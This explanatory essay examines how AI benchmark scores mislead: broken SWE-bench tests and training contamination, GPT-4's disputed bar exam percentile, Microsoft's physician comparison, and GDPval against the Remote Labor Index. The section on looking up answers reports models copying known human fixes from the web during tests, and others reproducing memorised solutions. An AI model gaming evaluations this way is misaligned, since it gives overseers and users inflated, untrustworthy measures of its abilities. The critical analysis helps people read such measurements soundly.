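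In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required the fix to be written in one specific way. One test imported a function called get_annotation, a name that did not appear in the problem description, so a model that fixed the fault but chose another name would fail. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not specify. One description covered a single fault, but the tests came from a human patch that had fixed three.

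The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI examined, which it chose because they were difficult for a strong model. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, which is still well above the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by a nonprofit that tests AI models, found a valid patch that the tests had wrongly rejected in only one of 27 problems. These results conflict less than they appear to, because METR looked for good patches that the tests had rejected, while OpenAI looked for tests that would reject a good patch. Even when a problem has such tests, a model may fail it because its patch is wrong.

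Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% as of 1 September, although the highest possible score would be about 84% if no model could pass those 82 problems. The model failed only 15 problems in total, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. Some of the tests may be less unfair than OpenAI's engineers thought. A good model can also sometimes guess what a project's maintainers would have wanted, and this one may have seen the answers.

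### Solutions in the training data

OpenAI first found evidence of contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description didn't clearly specify. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added the setting around version 4.1, which came after the code in the task.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns, to draw out details that could only have come from training. All three reproduced the human-written fix or exact task details for some problems. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. The experiment shows that exposure occurred, but it doesn't measure how many points exposure added to the scores.

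*BenchChecker* (2026) found that excluding the cases it classed as contaminated lowered the scores of the ten leading systems on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11.8% of their original value, or about nine points for a system that scored 80%. The reduction exceeded 20% on tasks that developers expected to take one to four hours, where remembering a solution presumably helps most. Such estimates are uncertain because it is hard to prove that a model recalled an answer. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) found that SWE-bench Verified was broadly susceptible to contamination, but confirmed fewer actual incidents.

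### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro because its contamination checks had found fewer and milder cases there. A day later, the LessWrong forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* argued that this was a mistake. Its author had audited 100 random tasks with Claude's help and found that many tests barely checked the feature in question. One test wrongly expected a filter meaning "is not one of" to return false for a value that was not in the list.

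OpenAI's own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, followed in July. OpenAI reported that the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher confirmed that 200 of these were broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while engineers who reviewed the same tasks separately counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and retracted its recommendation. The true share may be higher, because neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

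The top score was again higher than a model could get from the sound tasks alone. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every other task and no broken ones would score 70%. The leading model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least 75 or so of the broken tasks. Tests that check too little probably explain some of those passes. The engineers reported that 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks had tests weak enough to let incomplete fixes pass.

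### Looking up the answer

A model that has never seen a solution may still find it during the test. The original projects are public, so the human fix is usually on the web, and a carelessly prepared repository can include later versions of the code.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured the effect for Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% on SWE-bench Pro in the usual setup, but 73.0% when Cursor restricted internet access and removed the project's history. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Because Cursor made both changes at once, the 14-point fall cannot be attributed to the internet restriction alone, although most of the copying Cursor detected came from the web.

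The score of Cursor's own competing model fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, so there is less reason to suspect Cursor of favoring it. Jain also reports that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successes, or about 400 tasks. When it could no longer look up the fixes, it solved only about 100 fewer tasks. It could probably have solved most of the other 300 or so without retrieving the fix, though it may have remembered some of them from training.

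An engineer fixing a new fault can't copy a finished solution, though looking things up is part of the job. Epoch AI blocks network access in its SWE-bench Verified runs and deletes the repository's later history, and CAIS used similar protections on SWE-bench Pro. Blocking the web also prevents some legitimate research. Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings before OpenAI's audit because some models copied earlier fixes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

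### Errors in both directions

Overly strict tests, vague task descriptions and an unsuitable harness lower scores, while weak tests, contamination and answers found online raise them. These errors may not cancel out, and they can give two equally able models different scores.

Suppose that two models can each solve 80% of problems when the tests are fair, but 16% of the problems have tests that reject any fix except the original. A model that has never seen the solutions solves 80% of the other 84% and scores 67%, which is 13 points too low. A model that has memorized the details the unfair tests require also passes all of those tests and scores 83%, which is three points too high. The 16-point gap is entirely due to memorization.

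The size and even the direction of the error in a published score are therefore unknown. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI could correct the faulty problems and run the models again. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI has not published its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't easily do the same here. With those verdicts, anyone who had a model's result on each task could calculate its score on the sound tasks alone. Testers would still need to block access to the web and the project's history, and the model could still use what it remembers.

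### Comparing the models with engineers

The human score on SWE-bench Verified is not a useful baseline, because it is 100% by construction: every task comes with a human fix that passes the tests. The people who wrote those fixes knew the project, could discuss the problem with colleagues and often wrote the tests themselves. A fair comparison would give other engineers the same report and tools as the model, without showing them the tests. OpenAI ran no such comparison when it created the benchmark, though it expected a typical engineer to score below 100%. Claude Opus 5's 97% could well be higher than most engineers would score.

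OpenAI's reviewers estimated, rather than measured, how long each task would take a person. Brand and Denain cite an earlier METR trial in which engineers needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes for four tasks that the reviewers had rated at under 15 minutes. Four tasks are too few to correct the estimates, and the engineers' familiarity with the code is unknown.

Passing the tests is also a lower standard than an engineer normally has to meet. For its 2026 study, METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written patches without knowing who had written them. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for their strictness (they accepted only 68% of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had adopted). Some of the rejected patches were badly written, while others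 broke other code or didn't fix the fault. METR cautions that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so later models may do better.

Snorkel AI's Senior SWE-Bench (2026) also requires more than passing tests. In July, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 34.7% on it, compared with 97.0% and 96.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The tasks also differ, so the stricter standard explains only part of the gap. Even a perfect score on SWE-bench Verified would show little more than an ability to make small, clearly described repairs. About 87% of its tasks are bug fixes, while engineers also have to design new features and interpret vague requests.

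## GPT-4's bar exam percentile and the choice of human baseline

Nobody has measured how well a representative group of engineers would score on SWE-bench, but the US bar exam offers several groups of human scores to choose from, because aspiring lawyers take it every February and July. In March 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* stated that GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam with a score in the top 10% of test takers. Depending on the comparison group, the same score ranks from about the 90th percentile to the 45th. Later models overtook GPT-4 long ago, but the dispute is still a clear example of how much the choice of human group affects the comparison.

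### The exam and the score

The Uniform Bar Exam, which many states use to license lawyers, takes 12 hours over two days and is worth 400 points. Half of the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions. The rest come from six essays and two longer tasks, such as drafting a legal memo from supplied documents. Most states that use the exam set the pass mark between 260 and 270.

Two law professors and colleagues from Casetext, a legal AI company, gave GPT-4 the bar exam. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) report in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* that the model answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with an average of 68% for students. It scored 157 points on that section and 140 on the written work, for a total of 297. OpenAI gives the total as 298.

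OpenAI's report cites no source for the percentile. It may have come from a footnote in an early draft by Katz and colleagues, which converted the score using a percentile chart from "a recent exam administration". The organization that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, but Illinois published them for its own, similar exam until 2019, and Katz and colleagues used its February 2019 chart.

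### Four groups of test takers

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, objected to using February test-takers as the baseline because most of them have already failed the exam in July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating it. The median score was about 264 on the February 2019 chart and about 282 on a July chart, where GPT-4's score falls to the 68th percentile.

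July has repeat takers too. They make up about 23% of candidates nationally, and on the multiple-choice half they score 16 points lower than people taking the exam for the first time. Martínez had no chart for first-time takers alone, so he estimated their scores with a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Their official average on the multiple-choice half is 143.8. The examiners scale the written half to match, so he doubled this to get an overall mean of 287.6. He worked out the spread from New York's pass mark and first-time pass rate, and his results imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's score is then

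(298 − 287.6) / 35 ≈ 0.30

standard deviations above the mean, which is higher than 62% of first-time takers.

The last group consists of first-time takers who passed. Martínez removed everyone below 270, who made up about 31% of the distribution. Of the remaining 69%, the share that GPT-4 beat is

(0.62 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31) ≈ 0.45

or the 45th percentile. His abstract says the 48th, but that is the figure his own table gives for a score of 300.

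| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, February | About 90th | 95th | 69th |
| Illinois, July | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Replacing February test takers with July test takers accounts for more than 20 of the 45 points between the top and bottom rows. It is also the best-supported change, because it uses a published chart and needs no assumptions about the shape of the distribution. Limiting the group to first-time takers lowers the overall figure by only six points. That estimate depends on several assumptions, including that first-time takers' scores on each half are as spread out as everyone else's.

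Comparing GPT-4 only with people who passed answers a different question. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* quotes Martínez as saying that first-time takers are the most accurate comparison, unless the percentile is meant to compare GPT-4 with an actual lawyer. OpenAI had written "test takers", so the 62nd or 68th percentile is the fairer correction to its claim. Even the 45th percentile compares GPT-4 with people who had just spent months preparing for the exam, rather than with practising lawyers. Many experienced lawyers would probably do worse if they had to retake it without preparing.

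The 15th-percentile estimate for GPT-4's written work is probably a little too low. Martínez calculated it by removing everyone who scored below 135 on the written half, but a candidate can pass with weak essays and strong multiple-choice answers. If scores on the two halves correlated at 0.7, GPT-4 would be at about the 19th percentile among everyone who passed. It would still be well below the typical new lawyer on the part of the exam that most resembles legal work.

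### The reply, and the uncertainty in the score

Katz and Bommarito stood by the 90th-percentile figure when Martínez's first draft appeared, according to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023). They called it conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and used exam results from before the pandemic, which by anecdotal accounts had harmed law students' learning. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters.

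Neither argument addresses the repeat takers. If the pandemic did lower candidates' scores, GPT-4 would rank somewhat higher against more recent groups. But the July chart that puts it at the 68th percentile also predates the pandemic, so the pandemic can't explain the difference between the two months. Martínez's criticism leaves Katz and colleagues' main conclusion, that GPT-4 had passed the exam, largely intact. GPT-4's total would fall to 270 only if its essay marks were 28 points too high.

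An error that large is unlikely, but a smaller one is quite possible. Two of the researchers, a law professor and a licensed attorney, marked the written answers by comparing them with sample answers from real candidates. They tried to mark conservatively, asked colleagues to check some answers, and acknowledged that they couldn't reproduce the official process. Martínez points out that they reported no official marking guide and no training as bar exam graders, and that their own marking was not blind. The sample answers came from candidates who had passed, but the marks those answers received are unknown. If the researchers were nine points too generous, GPT-4's written work would fall from the 42nd percentile of first-time takers to the 24th.

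OpenAI's other results give some reason to suspect that GPT-4's bar exam essays were marked generously. GPT-4 scored between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on a school exam in English literature and around the 54th on the writing section of the GRE, a graduate admissions test. On both exams it did no better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. This isn't proof of generous marking, because legal essays may suit a language model better than literary ones.

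The multiple-choice score is more secure. Martínez ran the questions 50 times and got an average of 75.6%, almost exactly the original result, though the score varied with the prompt. With only an instruction to answer the question, GPT-4 scored 70.9%, which would put it at the 48th percentile of people who passed. With a detailed prompt that included worked examples, it scored 79.5%, which would put it at the 82nd. A difference of nearly nine points in the score moved GPT-4 by 34 percentile points because many candidates have similar scores. Scores on the whole exam are also close together, with 290 points at the 31st percentile of those who passed and 300 at the 48th.

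A percentile can therefore make a small difference in score look large. It is also reliable only if the model had not seen the questions during training. OpenAI checked its training data for them and found none, but *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a paper on training a smaller model for the exam, notes that outsiders cannot verify this.

Martínez adds that people take the exam closed-book, while GPT-4 had absorbed so much text in training that it was effectively taking it open-book. That comparison is debatable, since candidates memorize a lot of law too. More importantly, a person who passes has normally also completed law school, so examiners can assume they have many skills that the exam doesn't test, but no one can assume that a model with the same score has those skills.

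### Microsoft's diagnostic system and 21 physicians

The bar exam at least had scores from human candidates who took it under standard conditions. A company that runs its own human comparison has to set those conditions itself, and its choices can favour either side. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, announced that Microsoft's MAI-DxO system had correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of published medical cases, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians.

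In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into multi-step exercises. The physician or AI system starts with a short summary, such as a 29-year-old woman admitted with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, and can then ask questions and order tests before committing to one diagnosis. A language model with the full case file supplies only the information requested, and makes up plausible results for tests that the published case didn't include. Another model scores the diagnosis out of five, and four or more counts as correct.

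The marking seems reliable. Microsoft's physicians checked 112 diagnoses, half from the AI system and half from people, and disagreed with the automatic verdict on only five, four of which they thought were marked too strictly.

MAI-DxO makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. For example, one keeps a list of likely diagnoses, another looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and a third objects to expensive tests. The most accurate version, which runs several panels and combines their conclusions, got 85.5% of the cases right using OpenAI's o3. With only a simple prompt, o3 got 78.6%, so most of the lead over the physicians came from the underlying model.

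The 21 physicians worked in the US or UK and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen were in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They averaged 19.9%, and the best of them reached 41%. They saw only the 56 most recent cases, whereas MAI-DxO's 85.5% covers all 304. MAI-DxO scored 83.9% when Nori and colleagues ran it on the same 56, so the difference in cases doesn't explain the gap.

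*AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) criticizes the study for drawing on only 21 generalists. That sample is too small to show how physicians in general would do, but a difference of more than 60 points is much too large to be chance. A few hundred more generalists tested under the same rules would probably have scored about as badly.

The rules are a bigger problem. Microsoft barred the physicians from using search engines, language models and other outside resources. Restricting searches made sense because the cases and their answers are online, but an offline textbook would not have revealed the answers, and neither would most colleagues. The physicians had no time limit, but Microsoft asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. A physician trying to get one hard case right would probably take longer.

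Nori and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the physicians' result a "first-order approximation" and note that generalists might refer such cases to specialists. They also ask whether an AI system should be compared with one physician or a hospital team, and say it is unrealistic to expect any single doctor to master the full range of these cases. That makes scoring four times as high as a single doctor less surprising than the announcement suggests.

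They also warn that none of the patients were healthy or had a harmless condition, so the study could not measure false alarms. A system that always suspected something serious would not score lower on this benchmark for it, but in an ordinary clinic it could send many healthy people for biopsies. These results don't show how MAI-DxO would handle everyday illness.

The announcement also claimed that MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis more cost-effectively than physicians. The version with 85.5% accuracy spent $7,184 per case on tests and visits, while the physicians spent $2,963. A cheaper version spent about $2,400 and was 79.9% accurate. The highest accuracy and the lower spending therefore came from different versions. Even the expensive version cost less per correct diagnosis, at about $8,400 compared with $14,900 for the physicians.

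The study is good evidence that, on difficult cases, MAI-DxO beats a generalist working alone without references. Microsoft suggests that this matters for clinicians in remote or poorly equipped places, and it may, though most of them can still consult a textbook or call someone.

### What a human baseline has to specify

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, sets out what a developer should disclose about a human baseline. The developer should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how it recruited them, the conditions and resources they had, their results, and any differences between their test and the model's. Without a human baseline, the developer should explain why and offer another reference point, such as expert judgment. None of these requirements is specific to chemistry or biology.

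Incentives belong on the list as well. Martínez notes that bar candidates have little professional reason to score above the pass mark, so some may stop preparing once they feel safe. Their scores then understate what they could do. The two comparisons in this section differ on nearly every point:

| Condition | GPT-4's bar exam percentile | Microsoft's study |
|---|---|---|
| People | Illinois candidates, many of them repeat takers | 17 primary care physicians and 4 hospital generalists |
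| Incentive | A licence, but little reward for exceeding the pass mark | Asked to complete as many cases as possible |
| Resources | Closed-book | No outside resources |
| Time | 12 hours over two days | No limit, 11.8 minutes a case on average |
| Same questions as the model? | No, scores from different exams on similar scales | Yes for 56 cases, but the headline score covers 304 |

People and models can be given the same question in different forms. Katz and colleagues gave GPT-4 each part of an essay question separately, after finding that this produced more detailed answers, and lightly reworded the parts into full sentences. Human candidates get the whole question at once and have to divide their 30 minutes among its parts.

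Developers often leave out some of this information, as OpenAI did for the experts who answered GPQA Diamond. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' spring 2025 reports with the STREAM standard. It found that the reports included many of the recommended details inconsistently and that a few details appeared in none of them. Three reports are a small sample, and the finding covers all kinds of testing details, but the developers could usually have provided the missing information easily.

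### Average people, typical professionals and the best experts

OpenAI reported that GPT-3.5 scored 70% on MMLU. That is twice the score of the unspecialized online workers tested on the benchmark and about 20 points below the benchmark's estimate for experts. Someone could truthfully describe this result as superhuman or as well short of human experts, depending on which baseline they used.

The claim that a model beats the average person on a professional test is fairly weak, because most people have never studied the subject. An ordinary adult would fail the bar exam, and a model could do much better and still give dangerous legal advice. The comparison with an average person matters most to people who would otherwise have to manage without help.

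An employer or client choosing between a model and a person needs to know how the model compares with a typical professional. That comparison requires a representative sample of people who do the work, using their normal tools. An overall score can also hide large differences between parts of a job. Compared with people who passed the bar exam, GPT-4 was close to the middle overall only because a score well above the middle on multiple choice offset one far below it on written work. Its overall score would have been a poor guide for a law firm that mainly needed someone to write.

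The claim that a model exceeds the best experts is the hardest to support, because a tester has to find those experts and give them enough time and resources to do their best work. The top score in a small sample does not show how well the best experts would do. The best physician in Microsoft's study solved 41% of the cases, but the study tested only 21 physicians, all generalists, and a larger group would probably have included someone better. A specialist in the relevant disease might also have recognized a case that all 21 missed.

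## GDPval: a developer's own test of parity with professionals

In September 2025, OpenAI released GDPval, a benchmark meant to compare models with working professionals on tasks from their jobs. Professionals choose between a model's work and a human's. The name refers to gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. That December, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* called the new model the company's first to perform "at or above a human expert level" on the benchmark. But a test of whole freelance projects, published in October 2025, found that the best AI agent could complete only 2.5% of them.

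### How professionals wrote and graded the tasks

OpenAI built *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) around nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, its researchers picked the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. This gave 44 occupations, including lawyers, software developers, registered nurses, concierges and police supervisors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and each task went through about five human reviews.

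Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a professional's finished work, such as a legal brief, an engineering blueprint or a nursing care plan. The published results cover a public subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation. The median task in this subset takes five hours by the professionals' estimates.

Other professionals from the same occupation then ranked the unlabeled work of the human and the models. Each model attempted every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took more than an hour on average, so few outsiders could repeat the test. The graders may sometimes have guessed which work came from a model. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, for example, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

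Two graders agreed 71% of the time. If all their disagreements were random errors in a simple choice between two pieces of work, each grader would pick the better one about 82% of the time. A model that was better than the professional on every task would then score about 82% rather than 100%. Real graders probably agree more when the difference is obvious, and some disagreements are matters of taste. Even so, a score in the 80s may be close to the highest possible with this method.

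### What "win or tie" means

OpenAI's main measure is the share of comparisons in which graders rated the model's work as better than the human's or as good. A rate of 50% sounds like parity, but it can describe quite different results. Here are three invented models with 100 comparisons each:

| Model | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win-or-tie rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50% |
| B | 20 | 30 | 50 | 50% |
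| C | 35 | 30 | 35 | 65% |

Model A is as good as the professionals. Model B has the same rate but loses five comparisons for every two it wins. Model C is also as good as the professionals, but its rate is 65% because all the ties count in its favour. Any model exactly as good as the professionals will score 50% plus half the percentage of comparisons that end in ties.

Counting ties as successes makes sense for an employer, who would be satisfied with work as good as a professional's. It is misleading only when readers take a score above 50% to mean that the model is better than the professionals.

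In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 led, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals. It lost the other 52.4%, so it lost more often than it won. In December, GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% and lost 29.1%, so it won more often than it lost unless ties made up more than about 42% of all comparisons.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) gives the latest company-reported rates: 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The professionals could have won more often than GPT-5.5 only if ties made up about 70% of its comparisons. That is hard to believe, so OpenAI's counting of ties can't explain the result.

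The order of the top models is less certain. With 220 tasks, the standard error of a score near 85% could be as high as 2.4 points. GPT-5.5 Pro, which costs six times as much per token as GPT-5.5, scored slightly lower, at 82.3%.

### What the tasks leave out

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) acknowledges that the benchmark gives a model only one attempt at each deliverable. It doesn't test whether a model can revise a legal brief after a client's comments or work out what the client needs, which might not be a brief at all. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the second ability in a small experiment. They cut the prompts to 42% of their original length by removing details such as where to find data in the files, and GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

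The benchmark also excludes physical work and tasks that depend on conversations, proprietary software, personal data or extensive unwritten knowledge. A good score on the nursing tasks therefore shows that a model can write documents such as care plans, which is a small part of what nurses do.

A win-or-tie rate also treats every loss alike, whether the model's work was slightly less polished or dangerous. Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to rate a sample of GPT-5's losses by severity. The experts most often rated the model's work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They judged about 29% of the losses unfit for use, including roughly 3% that would have been catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so up to about 2% of all its work would have been catastrophic. The experts rated only GPT-5's losses, so there is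 no matching figure for the professionals, who also make serious mistakes.

GPT-5 would have done better on the same ratings if the pass mark had been lower. Its win rate was 39%, but at least 82% of its work was usable, assuming that all the work that beat or matched the human's was usable.

Presentation also affected the scores. GPT-5 often produced PDFs with stray black squares and badly laid-out slides. When the researchers told it to check its files carefully, its win rate rose by five points. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude's win rate was 45% to 48% on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides but only 14% on plain text, compared with 22% for GPT-5. The text tasks come from different occupations, so the file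 format may not be the cause. Still, the overall score may not apply for a buyer who mainly needs written answers.

### GDPval-AA: the same tasks with an AI judge

Artificial Analysis adapted OpenAI's tasks for its own benchmark, GDPval-AA. Models work in Stirrup, the firm's open-source harness, which gives them web access and a command line. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, an AI judge, originally Gemini 3 Pro, compares anonymous work from two models, and the results are converted into Elo ratings, much like Arena's chatbot ratings. Because the judge compares models with each other, the ratings show which models it prefers but don't measure how they compare with professionals.

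Artificial Analysis changed its rating scale between early June and July 2026, so ratings from before and after the change aren't directly comparable. An archived page from the firm lists GPT-5.5 at 1769 in early June, while OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), published in July, lists the same model at 1494. The firm also converts ratings into percentages by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. GPT-5.6 Sol's July rating of 1748 would become 62%, but this percentage doesn't measure how often the model matches an expert.

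OpenAI's July table used GDPval-AA instead of a win-or-tie rate against people, and its September table for GPT-6 Astra had neither. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its own test of Astra and found that it rated about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, Sol would win about 56% of contests against Astra. The difference is small, but it is surprising because OpenAI had introduced Astra as a major advance.

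One possible reason for the drop is that GPT-6 Astra did less work on each task. It averaged 24 turns (rounds of tool use), compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. Another benchmark from the same firm, AA-Briefcase, uses projects that last several weeks and have thousands of source files. GPT-6 Astra rated about 90 points above Sol on that benchmark, with better analysis but worse presentation. If the judge of GDPval-AA gives much weight to presentation, as OpenAI's human graders seem to have done, weaker presentation could also explain part of the drop.

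The AI judge appears to separate models more sharply than people do. In July, GPT-5.5 was 531 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro on GDPval-AA, which implies it would win about 96% of their contests. OpenAI's win-or-tie rates for the two models, 84.9% and 67.3%, would imply only about 73% under the same formula if ties are ignored. The harnesses may explain some of this difference. A single AI judge may also be more consistent than a group of professionals with different tastes, though that would not necessarily make it more accurate. OpenAI's own automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, slightly less often than the experts agreed with one another.

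### The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) at CAIS and Scale AI instead bought past projects from freelancers, mostly through the hiring site Upwork, and added some from elsewhere. The final set has 240 projects, including video games, product designs, architectural plans and data analyses. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the average took 28.9 hours. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private for testing.

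The AI agent gets the written brief and the input files. Human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. A project passes if they decide that a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as the commissioned work and that it satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass, so it too is a win-or-tie rate.

The best agent's score in October 2025 was 2.5%, or about six projects. Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because two people who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time. The evaluators also seem to have known which work was the human's, which could have made them harsher on the agents. Neither weakness is likely to have reduced a high score to 2.5%.

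### How all three results can be correct

Comparing the 2.5% with GPT-5.5's 84.9% is unfair because the latter came six months later. The closest score in time is Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6%, from September 2025. That gap is still very large, and differences between the tests' designs explain much of it.

| | GDPval | GDPval-AA | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 220 tasks, median 5 hours | Adapted from the same tasks | 240 projects, median 11.5 hours |
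| Instructions | Full context in the prompt | Based on OpenAI's prompts | Written project brief |
| Judges | Professionals, without labels | AI judge, without labels | Trained evaluators and subject experts |
| Pass mark | As good as a professional's work | Better than another model's work | As good as the freelancer's and acceptable to a client |
| Score | GPT-5.5, 84.9% (April 2026) | GPT-6 Astra, about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol (September 2026) | Best agent in the first results, 2.5% (October 2025) |

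Length matters because mistakes accumulate. Suppose a project consists of five tasks, and a client rejects the whole project if any one of them is done worse than a professional would do it. A model that matches professionals on 47.6% of such tasks, independently each time, would have only 2.4% of its projects accepted. Real projects don't divide so neatly, so the closeness to 2.5% is a coincidence, but the example shows how one model could get both scores. In GDPval itself, models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones.

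A strict pass mark has a similar effect. GDP.pdf, a test from the company Surge AI, contains questions about long professional documents, and an answer gets credit only if it meets every criterion. The test has 1,275 criteria for 100 documents, or about 13 per document. A model with a 92% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, would pass about a third of the questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 33.2%, according to Artificial Analysis.

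Mazeika and colleagues also describe GDPval's tasks as ones that many professions share, such as writing, web research and administration, while the projects in their Remote Labor Index include much more design, audio and video. A model that writes excellent reports might still be unable to produce a usable animation. The Remote Labor Index doesn't cover all freelance work either, because the researchers excluded projects that required talking to people. Neither benchmark tests whether a model can handle a client who changes the request halfway through.

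### How far the claim of parity holds

The evidence for parity is fairly strong for well-specified documents that a person can produce alone at a computer. Experienced people from the relevant occupations compared the models' work with that of other experienced professionals. In the first results OpenAI published, a rival's model beat its own, which suggests the test was not rigged in OpenAI's favor.

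It is harder to tell whether the later gains are as broad as they look. The prompts and files for the 220 tasks have been public since 2025, and OpenAI found that further training could improve an experimental GPT-5's performance on GDPval. A company that trains its models to make better spreadsheets and slides will raise its score and probably help its customers, but the improvement may not extend to other work. Results on longer tasks suggest that at least some of the improvement does. OpenAI's scores on Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional workflows in 55 fields, rose from 46.9% for GPT-5.5 to 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra.

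The claim doesn't extend to whole jobs. OpenAI itself wrote that most jobs are "more than just a collection of tasks that can be written down". Experts are often valuable because they notice that a client has asked for the wrong thing, and GDPval doesn't test this because its prompts already specify the right task.

Evidence from workplaces would be more convincing than any of these scores. OpenAI reports that its finance team used its coding tool, Codex, to review 24,771 tax forms and finished two weeks faster than the year before. It also says an employee in another department saved five to ten hours a week by automating reports. OpenAI sells Codex and selected these examples, which have no comparison group, but they do describe work that someone needed done.

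Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a professional would save by trying the model first. OpenAI had said that models complete GDPval tasks about 100 times faster than experts, but that figure leaves out checking. The average task takes a professional 404 minutes, and checking the model's work takes 109. If the professional redoes everything that falls short, the expected time in minutes is

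T = model's time + 109 + (1 − w) × 404

where w is the model's win rate. For GPT-5, with a rate of 39% and a working time of under five minutes, T is about 360 minutes, a saving of only 11%. GPT-4o, at 12.5%, would have made the professional slower. With GPT-5.5's 84.9% in the formula, and everything else unchanged, T falls to about 175 minutes, so the work would go a little more than twice as fast. That assumes the professional accepts ties and catches every serious error, and more than 60% of the remaining time would go on checking.

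## The GPT-6 Astra launch: two test setups and revised figures

OpenAI's September 2026 launch table for GPT-6 Astra had no comparison with professionals, but the announcement claimed parity with ordinary people. The model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games on which the company's previous model had scored 7.8%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for Astra on the same day, 99.9% with one harness and 62.7% with another. OpenAI changed several other figures in the announcement over the next two days.

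### Games without instructions

A player of ARC-AGI-3 sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games of at least six levels, with an easy first level and later levels that combine what the player has learned. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The designers also left out words, numbers and cultural symbols to limit how much general knowledge helps.

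There are 135 games. *Schema* (2026), a paper about a system for playing them, explains that 25 are public and that ARC Prize runs 55 "semi-private" ones itself and reserves another 55 for a competition. Astra's scores come from the semi-private games.

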